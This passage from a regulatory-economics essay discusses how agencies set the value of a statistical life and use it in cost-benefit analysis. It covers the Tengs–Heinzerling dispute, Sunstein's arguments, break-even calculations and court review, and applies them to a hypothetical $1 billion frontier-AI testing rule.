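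The actual cost of saving lives varies far more than the official values do. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

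Tengs and John Graham, who later headed OIRA, then asked what the country would gain by moving the money. They used 185 measures with national data. In a 1997 summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs estimated that these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1,230,000 years of life, or 60,200 more lives each year. Graham called the loss of those lives "statistical murder". The country could instead have saved as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. This saving is larger than the original budget because some measures save more money than they cost.

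Much of that money may never have been spent. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that EPA had put only 11 into effect. The agency had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, and a court had overturned 21 bans on asbestos products. Tengs told the Senate that the calculation assumed zero spending for only 20 measures, so it must have counted spending on at least 59 environmental measures that no agency required. Tengs replied that, according to experts she had interviewed, companies might have adopted some of them anyway. Heinzerling reasonably doubted this, since a company gains little by spending millions to protect strangers' health.

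The list also contained duplicates. Radiation controls at phosphorus plants, which Tengs cited in her summary as an example of waste at $5.4 million per year of life saved, appear five times among the 185 measures. Heinzerling also objected that Tengs and Graham ignored non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and that they discounted future years of life by 5 percent a year. At that rate, a year of life 42 years from now counts as an eighth of a year, which greatly reduces the calculated benefit of rules that prevent slow-developing cancers.

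Nobody can tell from the published work how much of the 60,200 would remain after these corrections. Either way, the figure is weak evidence against environmental rules, because more than half of the potential gain was in medicine and reallocating EPA's resources within the agency would have produced less than 2 percent of it. Tengs herself told the Senate that the papers were not about EPA.

Giving every agency the same VSL would remove little of this variation. EPA's and DOT's values for 2022 differ by 17 percent, while the median costs for medicine and toxin control differ by a factor of almost 150. A regulator also can't redirect private money. If the Commerce Department dropped a $1 billion testing rule, AI developers would keep the money and wouldn't have to spend any of it on clinics. Comparisons like Tengs's are more useful when Congress decides how to spend public money, for example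 on AI safety research.

### Whether one value should cover everyone

In *Valuing Life*, Sunstein (2004), a law professor who later ran OIRA under President Obama, called uniform values "a serious mistake". If he is right, making agencies agree would be the wrong goal. He argued that if the VSL is supposed to reflect what people would pay, it should be higher for cancer than for other causes of death, and higher for rich people than for poor ones. He accepted two complications: people often misjudge risks, and those who benefit from a rule don't always pay for it.

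The evidence on cancer is mixed. Viscusi's research found a premium of 20 percent for bladder cancer and a larger one for blood cancer, but the two direct comparisons that met EPA advisers' selection criteria found no premium.

In *Dollars and Death*, Sunstein and Eric Posner proposed that regulators learn from courts that award damages for deaths. Courts consider the individual who died and include the losses of dependents. *Dollars and Death* predicts that this approach would make rules less uniform and stricter. Counting dependents suits ordinary accidents better than a disaster that kills whole families, because such a disaster would leave fewer dependents to suffer the loss.

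In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2023), Sunstein puts more weight on who pays than he had before. He supposes that poor people have a VSL of $1 million and rich people $20 million, while the government uses an average of $10 million for everyone. A poor person would pay $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, but the government acts as if they would pay $100. If the government requires safer cars and buyers bear the cost, poor buyers may have to spend $100 on something worth $10 to them. If taxpayers fund the safety measure, or richer customers pay to protect construction workers, using the average helps the poor.

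The case for separate values is weaker for an AI disaster that threatens everyone. Carmakers can sell different amounts of safety to different buyers, but a rule that makes an engineered pandemic less likely protects rich and poor together. When everyone's risk falls equally, separate values add up to the same total as one average. Suppose a rule removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for two people, one with a VSL of $1 million and the other with a VSL of $19 million. They would pay $10 and $190, or $200 in total. Using their average VSL of $10 million for both gives the same total.

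Separate values would change the result only for harms that fall on particular groups, such as hospital patients in a cyberattack. The agency would then have to defend a value for each group, which went badly for both EPA and the CPSC. Who pays still matters when everyone shares the risk, because developers might pass the cost of testing on to poorer users. But a $1 billion rule costs only about $3 a year per American.

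### Working backwards from the cost

A regulator that wants a particular rule can look for assumptions that make the benefits exceed its cost. HHS's high value for a statistical life is 3.3 times its low one, and a premium for catastrophes could double either. The forecasts of AI disaster in the previous section differ by a factor of more than 140, and counting deaths worldwide at the American value multiplies the benefits by about 24, the ratio of the world's population to that of the United States. An official free to choose all four assumptions could change the estimated benefit by a factor of more than 20,000, so the analysis may only justify a decision that officials have already made.

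The suspicion that agencies choose values to justify their rules has some basis. Cecot and Hahn reported in 2020 that agencies do some of their analyses only after finishing the rule. In 2009, when the FDA corrected an underestimate of its drug-label rule's cost, it also added a $7 million value of a statistical life to the analysis. Viscusi warns that agencies may adopt a premium for children "to justify their regulation".

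An agency may not need to change its VSL to justify a costly rule. In 2007 FDA set manufacturing standards for dietary supplements that would cost about $164 million a year and produce $44 million in measurable benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the costs far exceeded those benefits even when FDA tried a VSL of $7 million. FDA issued the rule anyway, arguing that benefits it couldn't quantify made up the difference.

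Published ranges and break-even results make this kind of choice easier to see. DOT prescribes the low and high values that its analysts must test, so they can't pick a convenient range for each rule. The Transportation Security Administration, part of DHS, published a break-even analysis in 2009 when it required screening of all cargo on passenger planes, at a cost of $277 million a year. With a VSL of $5.8 million, the rule had to prevent one 119-death attack every 2.6 years, or one 840-death attack every 18.2 years, to break even. Readers who thought such attacks were much rarer could reject the case for the rule on that ground alone. Deaths made up nearly all of the damage, so readers could also work out that doubling the VSL would roughly double both intervals.

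Some break-even results vary too widely to constrain a regulator's decision. For a 2008 rule on passenger lists for private flights, US Customs and Border Protection calculated that the rule would have to cut the risk of an attack by an impossible 184 percent to break even if the attack killed four people. If the attack killed 1,000 people and caused extensive property damage, a cut of less than 1 percent would be enough. The agency used a VSL of $3 million in the first calculation and $6 million in the second, but most of the difference came from the assumed size of the attack. An AI regulator could choose its scenarios just as freely, so it should publish results for small and large disasters side by side.

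Outsiders also need a way to compare one rule with another. Circular A-4 already requires agencies to disclose and explain any change of method between rules. Robinson recommends a central collection of completed analyses, which would make undisclosed changes easier to catch. Viscusi says agencies should base their estimates on the average risk and publish a lower bound whenever they publish an upper one.

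### When the VSL changes the decision

An analyst can check whether the choice matters by calculating the VSL at which a rule breaks even:

break-even VSL = (cost − benefits other than preventing deaths) ÷ deaths prevented

An agency doesn't need to settle which value of a statistical life is right if a rule's break-even value falls outside the credible range. EPA's 2008 limits on pollution from boat engines and garden equipment would cost about $190 million in 2030 and prevent at least 307 deaths. Without counting any other benefits, the rule breaks even if preventing a death is worth about $600,000, so it passes at every official value.

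The benefits and costs of a 2008 rule requiring sprinklers in nursing homes were much closer. With a VSL of $5 million and a 7 percent discount rate, the Medicare agency put the benefits at $722 million and the costs at $715 million. A VSL of $4 million would have reversed the result. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits exceeded the costs by $185 million and would still have exceeded them with the lower VSL.

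HHS's low and high values lead to different conclusions about whether the $1 billion AI rule is worth its cost only if the rule would prevent between 47 and 152 deaths a year. For DOT's and EPA's values, that range is 70 to 85. Because forecasts of the risk vary so widely, an estimate is unlikely to fall between 70 and 85, though it could well fall between 47 and 152. The regulator should therefore estimate the deaths prevented first, and spend time on the VSL only if the result is close to break-even.

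Mistakes in close cases also do less harm. If the rule prevents 77 deaths a year, its benefits exceed its cost by about $93 million at DOT's value and fall short by about $91 million at EPA's. Choosing the wrong value would waste less than a tenth of the rule's cost. Misjudging the risk by a factor of ten could waste nearly all of that cost, or fail to prevent hundreds of deaths a year.

### What courts check

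AI developers could also challenge the analysis in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". When they review cost-benefit choices, they usually ask whether the agency gave a reasonable explanation, not whether they would have made the same choice. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a data-collection rule issued by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, even though the agency had not quantified the benefit of preventing financial crises. The judges wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable".

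Sunstein wrote in 2018 that an agency using an extreme VSL, such as $1 million or $30 million, would face a heavy burden of justification. HHS's range, from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, lies between those figures. Published research also supports the values, so a court would probably accept any of the three from an AI regulator that explained its choice.

Judges sometimes examine an agency's economic analysis more closely. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned EPA's asbestos ban partly because it disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. In the 2023 window-cord case, the court faulted the CPSC's undisclosed data and cost estimates but not its VSL. Viscusi, who has reviewed cases about discount rates, warns that an agency needs strong economic evidence for the rate it chose, even if it cites OMB's guidance. The same probably applies to a VSL. A regulator that borrowed HHS's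 values should therefore put the underlying studies on the public record and explain why they suit deaths caused by AI.

### What has changed since early 2024

In early 2024, a weak cost-benefit analysis looked unlikely to stop a frontier-AI rule. Agencies withdrew only about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, and not always because of the analysis. OIRA's reviewers could rarely use the numbers to weaken a rule, because most analyses contained few. Cecot and Hahn found that only 37 of 167 major rules from 2015 to 2018 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. Most lawsuits concerned procedure or legal authority, and agencies typically won about 70 percent of them.

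That June, in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now interpret such laws themselves. They still review an agency's choice of VSL for reasonableness, though some may trust agencies less on that too. The change matters more for vague statutory terms. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, judges would have the last word on what "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" means.

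The larger change came in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. During his first term the requirement was two for one. GAO found in 2021 that three of the five agencies it examined had not had to postpone any planned rules, but the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects. The ten-for-one requirement is harder to meet, especially for a new AI office with no old rules of its own to repeal. The office would have to ask the rest of the Commerce Department for rules to repeal, unless Congress exempted it or set deadlines that overrode the order.

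EPA's 2026 decision to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone created another obstacle. If OIRA expected the same of other agencies, an AI regulator would publish the full cost of testing in dollars but describe the deaths that testing might prevent only in words.
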